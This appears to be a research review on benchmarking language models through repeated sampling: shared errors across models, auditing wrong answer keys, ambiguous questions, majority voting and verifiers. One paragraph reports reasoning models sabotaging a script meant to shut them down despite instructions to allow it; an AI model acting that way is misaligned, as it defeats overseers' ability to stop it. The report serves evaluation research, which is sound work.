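Part of the gap arises because Tan and colleagues start from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answers correctly, while Ding leaves those questions out. If gpt-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions, in line with its overall accuracy, then the Claude models made the same mistake on 25% to 42% of those 24. Tan and colleagues' test is also stricter, because it requires all 16 answers from each model to match, while Ding compares only each model's most common answer.

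The two findings can also both be true as reported. Tan and colleagues don't say how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance. In free text this would seldom happen, so an overlap of 9.6% could be small and still far above chance.

Answer format could explain much of the remaining difference. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, whereas free text allows almost any mistake. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles with open answers, found 18,866 different wrong responses.

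Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the overlap on two large multiple-choice datasets. With four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. With mostly ten options, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% by chance. So the raw overlap drops when there are more options. A standard correction for chance is to divide the excess over the chance rate by the largest possible excess:

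(0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40 for four options

(0.42 − 0.127)/(1 − 0.127) ≈ 0.34 for mostly ten options

After this correction, the two datasets are much closer, so the number of options explains most of the difference between them. It doesn't explain why the overlap is well above chance in both. Bradley found the same excess among 37 models on MMLU-Pro: every pair shared more wrong answers than random choice would produce. (Seven questions had at least 36 of the 37 models on one wrong answer, and in six of them the test itself was at fault.)

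Whether a question has answer options may matter more than how many it has. Test writers choose wrong options that look plausible, which gives different models the same few mistakes to make. In Althoubi's data, the collision index was about as high with ten options as with four. It was lower on every open-ended maths set in nearly all comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that miss a multiple-choice question pick the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that an attractive wrong option is a frequent cause.

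Liu's results seem to support this too, but they are less reliable. The four models gave the same wrong answer to none of the AIME problems and 0.4% of MATH-500, compared with 3.0% of GPQA and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to its ten answer options, which force wrong answers to coincide, but GPQA's four options should do this more. The majority vote of these large models was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 83% in Althoubi's runs, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the grading. The open-ended OlympiadBench also had a higher rate than GPQA, at 4.0%.

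All these comparisons change the questions along with the format. A cleaner test would give the same models the same questions with and without the answer options. Until someone runs that test, format is a good explanation for part of the difference between Tan and Ding, but question difficulty and model strength could also contribute. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when the models come from different companies.

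A second model is more useful as a check when its mistakes overlap less with the first model's. Adding a second model improved Tan and colleagues' detection of repeated mistakes on SciQ. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a simpler check, which flags an answer when a second model assigns a low probability to the answer's words. Neither method can catch a mistake that both models would make.

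Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how often that happens with true-or-false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using classifiers that read each model's internal activity, they found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, these correlations imply that both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time within a family and 8.2% across families. The measured averages were 9.8% and 8.9%. Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps only a little. Choosing a more accurate one can help more. If the second model accepted 10% of false claims instead of 20%,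 the shared errors across families would fall from 8.2% to 5.1%.

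## When the answer key is at fault

When a model is consistently marked wrong on a question, the tally looks the same whether the model is repeating a mistake or the answer key is wrong. To judge which is more likely, a tester needs to know how often answer keys are wrong and how often the model contradicts correct ones.

### How strongly a contradiction counts against the key

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong. A strong model will usually find the true answer to those questions, so suppose it consistently contradicts 90% of the wrong keys. It also repeats some mistakes of its own, and so consistently contradicts 3% of the correct keys. In 1,000 questions, that makes 45 contradictions of wrong keys and 28.5 of correct ones. The chance that a consistent contradiction points to a wrong key is

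(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03) ≈ 61%

A weaker model might contradict 30% of the correct keys. Then the 45 wrong keys are mixed in with 285 of the model's own mistakes, and the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 14%

The same category therefore changes meaning as models improve. When a weak model is consistently wrong, the question is probably too hard for it, but when a model that rarely errs is consistently wrong, the key needs checking. The result also depends heavily on the share of wrong keys:

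| Wrong keys in the benchmark | Model contradicts 3% of correct keys | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 61% | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 88% | 69% | 43% |
| 40% | 95% | 86% | 67% |

Drawing more samples from the same model hardly changes these figures, because the model keeps repeating its consistent mistakes. A second model helps, but less if it shares those mistakes. If a second model had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, a shared contradiction would raise the 61% to 98%. If it repeated half of the first model's consistent mistakes, the figure would be only 74%. Models share many mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that answer questions about images unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions. But when two of them were wrong on the same question, they chose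 the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance.

A loose rule for flagging suspicious answer keys produces mostly false alarms. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. An automated check of 998 of these questions found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%.

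Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, get better results by taking the strength of each model into account. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions and modelled the chance that a model of ability θ matches the key as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and c is the floor set by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would match the key. They fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, models match the key less often as they get stronger, which is what a wrong key would produce.

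Leaving aside questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 questions that this method ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key gave 91.5%, and counting disagreement among all the models gave 73.5%. However, GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong after weighing the judgements of several strong models, so mistakes that strong models share could inflate these figures.

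### What audits have found

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model missed. They removed faulty questions and corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong.

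Fourteen of the benchmarks use text alone. From their 3,062 questions, the researchers removed 310 and corrected the keys of 26, so faulty questions were far more common than plain key errors. From the fifteenth, a set of questions about images, they removed 352 of 600. These are the results for six of the text benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed or corrected | Average errors per model | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
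|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 72 | 26.4 → 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 → 4.3 | 77% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 30 | 17.3 → 4.3 | 75% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 27 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 → 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school maths | 270 | 2 | 20.5 → 19.5 | 5% |

Faults in the benchmark caused most of the last few errors on HotpotQA, but almost all of those on the high-school maths questions were the models' mistakes. A tester therefore can't assume that the last few errors on an old benchmark all come from faults in the benchmark.

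The GSM8K row also shows that checking only one model's errors can miss many faulty questions. Revising 27 questions removed only about 5 errors per model, so the average model had matched the key on about 22 of the 27. A model can still reach the keyed answer when a question is badly worded. The 90% in the calculation above is therefore plausible for a plainly wrong key but much too high for a vague question.

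Hard benchmarks can have even more faults, since few people can check them. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but the ranking of the models stayed similar.

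With so many errors in the answer key, even a mediocre model's contradictions are worth checking. If 42% of the keys were wrong and the model consistently contradicted 30% of the correct ones, the key would be wrong in 68% of the consistent contradictions.

Coding benchmarks use automatic tests in place of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used repeated sampling to choose which problems to check. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each of 500 programming problems and picked out 138 that the model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). One problem's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.

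The grading program can also reject a correct answer, which produces the same tally as a wrong key. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, drawn from four physics benchmarks. They attributed 143 of the failures to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. In one case the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had it in the equivalent form √6P/18. In another, the key wrongly gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. Its writer had made a mistake in the last step, and the right answer was 2 − √2.

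### The last few errors on GPQA Diamond

When models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, a few wrong answer keys can account for much of the remaining error. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard ranks GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash second at 95.3%. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the leader's errors amount to about seven questions and its lead to about two. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard no longer adds new models because the benchmark is saturated.

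GPQA Diamond should have fewer wrong answer keys than most benchmarks. It includes only questions that two expert checkers answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. But the checkers could have agreed with a wrong key, and later checks have been small. Liu's review of shared mistakes, for example, covered only six questions.

Land and Bikel found that stronger models matched the key less often on 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed. They didn't judge whether those keys were wrong, because that takes expertise in each field. If all six were wrong and GPT-6 Astra contradicted every one, those faulty keys would account for most of its seven or so errors, but if all six were right, the errors could all be the model's own.

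If 5% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score only 95%, which is less than GPT-6 Astra's score. So either fewer than 5% of the keys are wrong, or the model's answers match some of the wrong ones.

### Why checking only the misses raises the score

Many audits check only the questions that models miss, since most of the faults are probably there. Such an audit can't lower the score of the model whose misses it checks. Correcting a key can turn a miss into a right answer, and removing m missed questions changes a score of k/n to k/(n − m). When the model's answer matches a wrong key, the audit doesn't check that question, and the answer still counts as right.

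The physics audit shows how large the effect can be. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, in the run that Ansari and colleagues used to choose what to check. Their reviewers found 86 of the 98 faulty. Removing those left 116 questions, 104 of which the model had already passed. In separate runs, its average score rose from 47.3% on the full set to 78.7% on the remaining questions. Removing questions could explain the whole rise, since 47.3% of 202 is about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of 116.

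If the 86 questions were faulty, removing them was right. But nobody checked the 104 that the model passed, so the corrected score is probably somewhat too high. Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often had a correct solution to a question whose key was wrong, so they did not simply remove the questions it couldn't solve.

Models can match faulty keys, sometimes because they have seen them in training. Land and Bikel found that one model built to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the keys they had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible as written. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes that weren't in the problem description. Image classifiers show the same effect. According to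 *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), larger classifiers tended to do worse than smaller ones on mislabeled images after the labels were corrected.

An audit of one model's misses also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose model A answers X, model B answers Y, and the key lists Y. If the auditor finds that X is correct, A gains a point and B loses one. But if the key had wrongly listed X, A would have been marked correct, so the auditor would not have checked the question and B would not have received the point it deserved. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with existing labels to choose what people should relabel, warns that this could bias Claude's results.

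### A fairer audit

A fairer audit also checks a random sample of questions on which the model matched the key, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *From Small to Large*, after testing twelve models on four medical benchmarks. They mixed together 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve missed, and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve got right.

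The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, saw only the question, the options and the answer key. It chose its own answer first and then rated the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, re-examined every objection. An objection counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Checked | Objection stood | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
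|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even among questions that all twelve models missed, the answer key was plainly wrong or outdated for only 18%. Another 43% had a second defensible answer or some other flaw. Removing all 125 questions that drew objections increased every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking.

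It is reassuring that the auditor found no faults in the random set, but with only 60 questions checked, up to 4.9% of the questions that all the models got right could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. The auditor was also a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the twelve models it was checking, in which case it would miss the wrong keys that they had all matched. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for clinicians to review.

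A persuasive solution can sway human reviewers. Those who checked the 250 physics questions saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before they decided. When two people reviewed the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time. On two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the key. These reviewers checked every selected question, whether or not the model had passed it, and found faults in 30 of 50 questions on one benchmark and 21 of 56 on the other. The high fault rates therefore don't come only from checking questions the model got wrong.

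An audit should also look for faults that help the model. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task from SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. For 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, the fault they named most often was that the tests were weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass.

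A tester can check a random sample of the matches to estimate how many of them have wrong keys. Suppose a model matches the key on 800 of 1,000 questions. Reviewers check all 200 misses and find that the model was right on 50, which would raise its score from 80% to 85%. They then check 100 random matches and find two wrong keys. At that rate, about 16 of the 800 matches are wrong answers counted as right, so the best estimate of the score is 83.4%. The 95% confidence interval for two in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the true score could be from 79.4% to 84.8%. The lower end is below the original 80%. Checking only the misses could not have shown this, because it can never lower the score.

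## Two competing answers

Neither the solve rate nor entropy can show that a question has two competing answers. The solve rate doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed, and a tie can have the same entropy as a clear lead, as in the example from Xiao and colleagues.

### Measuring a split

Two simpler measures work better together. The *top-two share* is the combined share of the two most common answers, and the *gap* is the difference between them.

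| Answer shares | Entropy (bits) | Top-two share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 for each of five answers | 2.32 | 0.40 | 0 |

A tester needs both the gap and the top-two share. The gap is also 0 when five answers tie, and the top-two share is also high when nearly all the samples agree. One workable rule requires a top-two share of at least 0.80 and keeps the earlier 70% limit on the leader's share of the two answers' combined samples. Only the first row meets both conditions. The cut-offs are conventions, so a tester should fix them before looking at the results.

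Small samples exaggerate the gap between the two answers' shares, because the leading answer is whichever happened to come up more often. If a model's true split is even, the average gap is 0.18 in 20 samples and 0.08 in 100.

A split can have several causes. To find out which one applies, a tester changes the question or the prompt and samples again.

### A question with two readings

"Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two right answers, because it could refer to the 1967 film, in which Sterling Holloway voiced the snake, or the 2016 film, in which Scarlett Johansson did. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, point out that the effect of this ambiguity depends on the model. A model that knows both films may answer Holloway in some samples and Johansson in others, while one that knows only the 2016 film will answer Johansson every time.

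To test for ambiguity, the tester writes one version of the question for each reading and samples answers to both. If ambiguity caused the split, nearly all answers to the 1967 version should be Holloway and nearly all answers to the 2016 version should be Johansson. The problem is then in the original question, and an answer key that lists only one of the two actors marks correct answers wrong. If the answers to either version are still split, there is another cause.

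In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) describe a case where clarifying the prompt changed the meaning of a result. Reasoning models had often sabotaged a script that would shut them down before they finished a set of problems, even though the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. When other researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared.

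Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the test can both miss ambiguity and suggest it where there is none. A model that lacks the facts for one reading may give the same answer to both versions, which hides the ambiguity. Two readings can also share a right answer. For example, the world's tallest building may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. False signs of ambiguity can arise when a model's answers change with the wording even though the meaning stays the same. A tester can check for this by also sampling a reworded question that still doesn't name the film.

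Nahum and colleagues propose counting the distinct interpretations of a question without answering any of them. Their method detected ambiguous questions slightly better than methods that compare answers, with an average AUROC of 0.63 against 0.61. Both figures are close to 0.5, the score for guessing.

A model could avoid the split by asking which film the user means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models can often identify a question as ambiguous when asked, but rarely ask for clarification in ordinary use.

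### Two methods with different results

On a maths problem, the samples may split between answers because they use different methods. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) traces a model's sampled solutions to a problem about a school that sells adult and child tickets over two days. Some solutions add up the sales by day and others by type of ticket. Both methods should give the same total, but the greedy solution's total is slightly wrong, while another solution's is correct. When two sound methods give different totals, the model has made an error in at least one of them.

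Sometimes one method doesn't fit the problem. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, changed one condition in each of 635 maths problems. In about half of them, the change made the original method give a wrong answer. In one altered problem, a girl earns $4 per mowing only after her first four mowings, but the original method counts $4 for every mowing. Answers from the original method made up 18.5% of the wrong majority votes on problems based on GSM8K and 5.6% on those based on MATH-500.

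A tester can first label each sample with its method. If nearly all the samples that add up by day give one total and nearly all the others give a second, the method probably explains the split. The tester can then tell the model which method to use and sample again. If the method is the cause, each method should produce mostly one answer. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) imposed strategies in this way on logic-style problems and found that choosing the best strategy for each problem would have raised accuracy significantly, but that the models didn't reliably choose it themselves.

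The first word of a response can have a similar effect. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), making a model begin with "Okay", "Let" or "To" changed whether it worked straight through a problem or went back to check its steps. On arithmetic problems with altered rules, forcing the checking style improved performance by up to 60%. Forcing a method can therefore change the accuracy as well as the split, which is a reason to label the original samples before forcing one.

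### A tempting wrong answer

Orgad and colleagues asked which letter is missing from every US state's name. The samples split evenly between Q, which is correct, and X. X is rare enough to be plausible, but it appears in Texas and New Mexico.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) studies such answers on multiple-choice benchmarks. It calls a wrong option informative if it is the most likely response for models at some level of ability. As ability rises, the right answer must at some point become more likely than that option, and a model near this point will split its answers between the two. Such a split may therefore disappear in a slightly stronger model. Recording which wrong option a model picks, and not just whether it is wrong, about doubled the information each question gave about a model's ability.

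To test whether a wrong option's appeal caused the split, a tester can replace that option with a different wrong one and sample again. If it did, few of the new samples should contain the replacement and most should contain the right answer. If the model was guessing between the two options, the replacement should appear in about as many samples as the original did. Free-text questions have no option to replace, but the tester can ask the model whether any state's name contains an X. If it reliably names Texas, it had the fact that rules X out.

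A tester can also check whether the wrong answers pile up on the suspected option by more than chance. Suppose a question has four options, and 9 of 20 samples are wrong. If the wrong samples fell evenly on the three wrong options, the probability that at least 8 of the 9 would land on the suspected one is

9 × (1/3)⁸ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁹ ≈ 0.001

This only works if the tester names the option before seeing the tally. The number of tests matters too. On one task in *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, 5 of 50 questions passed a test like this individually, but none did after correcting for the 50 tests.

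### No reason to choose either answer

A model may also have to choose between two answers with no basis for preferring either. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models to choose the better of two summaries of a news article. The summaries were almost the same length, and each model judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts, depending on the model and the prompt layout. In most cases, the models tended to choose the summary next to the article.

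Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback that a judge uses when it can't distinguish the summaries by quality. The evidence for this is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were, on average, barely more similar than the others (0.876 against 0.868).

The natural test is to add a neutral answer. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges call two summaries equal and had them assess each criterion separately, verdicts depended on the order 44% to 65% less often. The effect was even stronger in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). An earlier study had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and its choices seemed to rank the countries. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they forced a choice, but GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison when they offered it. This shows that the ranking depended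 on the forced choice, though the model may not have been indifferent, since its training may favour neutral answers about the value of human lives.

A judge that is indifferent between two answers can still give the same one in every sample. If it falls back on position, the split appears only when the tester swaps the order, so it helps to count answers by position as well as by content. A model may repeat itself even when the prompt asks for variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was supposed to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time gave the same number in all 200 calls.

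### Splits on clear questions

Graham and colleagues tried to exclude ambiguity and indifference in advance, so that any remaining split in the answers would count as a real contradiction. They wrote 175 short questions, each with high stakes or an obviously good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, or what tools the model has. The model could answer in its own words. If it answered every time that a question was unclear, that counted as one consistent position.

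A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read all 20 sampled answers to each question together and put two answers in different groups only if no single agent could sincerely give both. The score is the entropy of the answers across these groups, using natural logarithms, so it is 0 when all the answers fall in one group and 0.69 when they split evenly between two.

The 16 general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A model would score about that if its answers split evenly on 1 question in 12 and took one position on each of the rest. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. This test can miss rarer contradictions, because a position that a model takes 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 samples.

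Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on one narrow kind of material, such as code with security flaws, did much worse. When asked who it was, the original GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Its average score was 0.89. A question whose answers take only two positions can't score above 0.69, so on many questions this version must have taken three or more, which is scatter rather than a two-way split. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data prevented the problem in models trained on politically slanted economics answers.

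The judge was reliable in several checks. When given the same answers in a different order, it gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether they contained one position or more. The choice of questions is a bigger concern, because Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of a clear answer resembles what AI companies train their models to produce, which could favour the general-purpose models. The two least consistent fine-tuned models had lost 16 and 20 points on GSM8K, so their contradictions may partly reflect lost ability.

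The study suggests that some of the inconsistency reported in general-purpose models comes from the questions. When such a model splits evenly on a question, the tester should rule out ambiguity and indifference before calling the split a contradiction.

### A majority vote on a split question

A majority vote picks one of the competing answers, but with a small lead the winner is largely a matter of luck. If only two answers occur and the leader's true share is p, its chance of winning a vote of n samples, with n odd, is the probability that it appears more than n/2 times:

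| Leader's true share | Wins a vote of 9 | Wins a vote of 51 | Wins a vote of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 62% | 76% | 92% |
| 60% | 73% | 93% | over 99% |
| 70% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model's answers split 55/45, two testers who each take the majority answer from 9 samples will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), barely more than chance. With 51 samples each, they will agree 64% of the time.

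A vote over more samples is more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason. If the right answer has the 45% share, a single sample is right 45% of the time, a vote over 9 samples 38% of the time, and a vote over 51 samples 24% of the time.

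When two answers split 55/45, a majority vote needs about 270 samples to pick the more common one 95% of the time. A formal guarantee for a 60/40 split takes over 20,000 samples, according to *BARS*. Halving the gap between the answers roughly quadruples the number of samples a vote needs. It only doubles the number when a verifier, a model that checks the solutions, chooses the answer, according to research reviewed in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026).

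### How strong a verifier has to be

A verifier can help only if its verdict is stronger evidence than the votes it overrules. To calculate how much stronger it must be, Agrawal and colleagues drew four solutions per problem from small open models and measured how often an answer was right given its number of votes. On a development set from GSM8K, answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time, those with two votes 51.1%, and those with three 77.8%.

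The strength of a verdict is its likelihood ratio, Λ, which is how many times more often the verifier approves a right answer than a wrong one. To justify overturning a 3–1 majority, Λ must exceed the odds that a three-vote answer is right divided by the odds for a one-vote answer:

(0.778/0.222) / (0.097/0.903) ≈ 32.6

The paper gives 32.4, presumably from unrounded figures. Choosing a one-vote answer over the leader in a 2–1–1 split requires a Λ above 9.7. In a 2–2 tie, the votes favour neither answer, so any Λ above 1 is enough.

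When the small models checked their own solutions, Λ was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. Values this low can help settle a tie but can't justify overturning any majority. On the altered mowing problem, the model copied the new payment rule word for word and still approved the solution that didn't apply it. For a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, Λ was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. If exactly one of two tied answers is right, the approved one is 62% likely to be right when Λ is 1.6 and 92% likely when Λ is 11.8.

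The final scores fit these calculations. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points when the same model did the checking and rose by 3.5 to 5.9 points when gpt-oss-120b did. Those checks required a structured list of conditions, and gpt-oss-120b did even better when it could reason freely. gpt-oss-120b had also helped approve the altered problems for the test, but it raised accuracy on the original problems too. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure how well it would have done by solving the problems itself.

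The threshold of 32.4 is an average over many problems, most of which don't have an even split. If a model's true split on a question is 50/50, four samples will come out 3–1 half the time. The majority is then due to chance, and a much weaker verdict from the verifier could justify overturning it. Drawing more samples before calling the verifier would show whether the true split is close to even.

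### Asking a model to describe its own split

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, which could be saved if a model could summarize its split in one reply, such as "probably Holloway, but could be Johansson." *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called SelfReflect, which measures how well such a summary represents the model's samples. A second model reads either the summary or 50 real samples, then predicts hidden words in a fresh answer. A lower score means its predictions are more similar in the two cases, so the summary represents the samples better.

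The researchers tested 16 standard models and four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions. These are three of the results, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Plain greedy answer | Summary in one reply | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 85 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 97 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 96 | 105 | 91 | 90 |

Asking for all the possibilities in one reply didn't consistently beat a plain answer that mentions only one. Summaries of real samples did better for nearly every model.

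Results from Qwen2.5 72B show why. On 36% of the questions, its one-reply summary, written after step-by-step reasoning, offered several answers although its samples all agreed. Its plain answer had the opposite fault on 46% of the questions, giving one answer although the samples contained several.

Newer large models are better at listing the alternatives. On 100 ambiguous questions, Tang and colleagues compared a single request for all plausible answers with 50 ordinary samples. They scored each method by F1, which rewards finding the valid answers without adding invalid ones. The single request scored 68 with GPT-5.5 and 23 with the small Qwen3-4B, compared with 62 and 33 for the samples.

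But a list of answers doesn't show how often the model would give each one. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack this kind of self-knowledge. Different models agree with a set of statements at similar rates, so a model can predict its own rate fairly well by describing a typical model. It would need self-knowledge to predict how it differs from other models, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for predicting this accurately.

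## Telling uncertainty from systematic error

A model can get a question wrong because it is uncertain and its answers vary, or because it repeats a systematic error. A single wrong answer doesn't show which. Repeated sampling distinguishes the two cases, because a majority vote removes occasional departures from the most common answer but keeps an error that is itself the most common answer.

### Dividing the error on one question

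Unless two answers are exactly tied, a vote over enough samples almost always returns the modal answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a bound on how quickly this happens. If a model gives m different answers and the modal one leads the runner-up by a share γ, a vote of K samples returns the modal answer with a probability of at least

1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

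For two answers that split 55/45, the bound guarantees 95% at about 600 samples. About 270 are enough in practice, so the bound is conservative, but it applies to any number of distinct answers.

Whether this helps depends on whether the modal answer is right. With s for the solve rate and a for agreement, the share of wrong samples on a question divides exactly into two parts:

1 − s = (a − s) + (1 − a)

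The *systematic part*, a − s, is the modal answer's share of samples minus the right answer's share. It is 0 when the modal answer is right, because agreement and the solve rate are then equal. The *variable part*, 1 − a, is the share of samples that differ from the modal answer. Voting removes the variable part but not the systematic part.

The table applies this to the example 20-sample tallies from the grid of categories. It assumes that the tallies match the model's true shares and that no mistake on a scattered question appears more than twice.

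| Category | Tally | Error | Systematic part | Variable part | Error after a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 19 right, 1 wrong | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Usually right | 15 right, 5 assorted mistakes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right against wrong | 10 right, 9 make one mistake, 1 other | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scattered, right answer leads | 3 right, 17 spread | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
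| Consistently wrong | 19 make one mistake, 1 right | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Usually the same mistake | 15 make it, 5 other mistakes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wrong against wrong | 10 make one mistake, 9 another, 1 right | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Scattered, right answer absent | 20 spread | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Voting may not help even when a large part of the error is variable. In the last row, 90% of the error is variable, but the vote is always wrong because the right answer never appears. Voting lowers the error by 1 − s, to 0, when the modal answer is right, but raises it by s, to 1, when the modal answer is wrong, because the vote then discards any right samples among the departures.

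This division requires an answer key with one answer per question. If the key accepts several, the tester should first count them as the same answer, because otherwise the solve rate can exceed agreement and make the systematic part negative. Small samples inflate the systematic part. If a model has a 50% chance of giving the right answer and a 50% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, the true systematic part is 0, but the estimate from 20 samples averages 0.09 because the wrong answer sometimes leads by chance.

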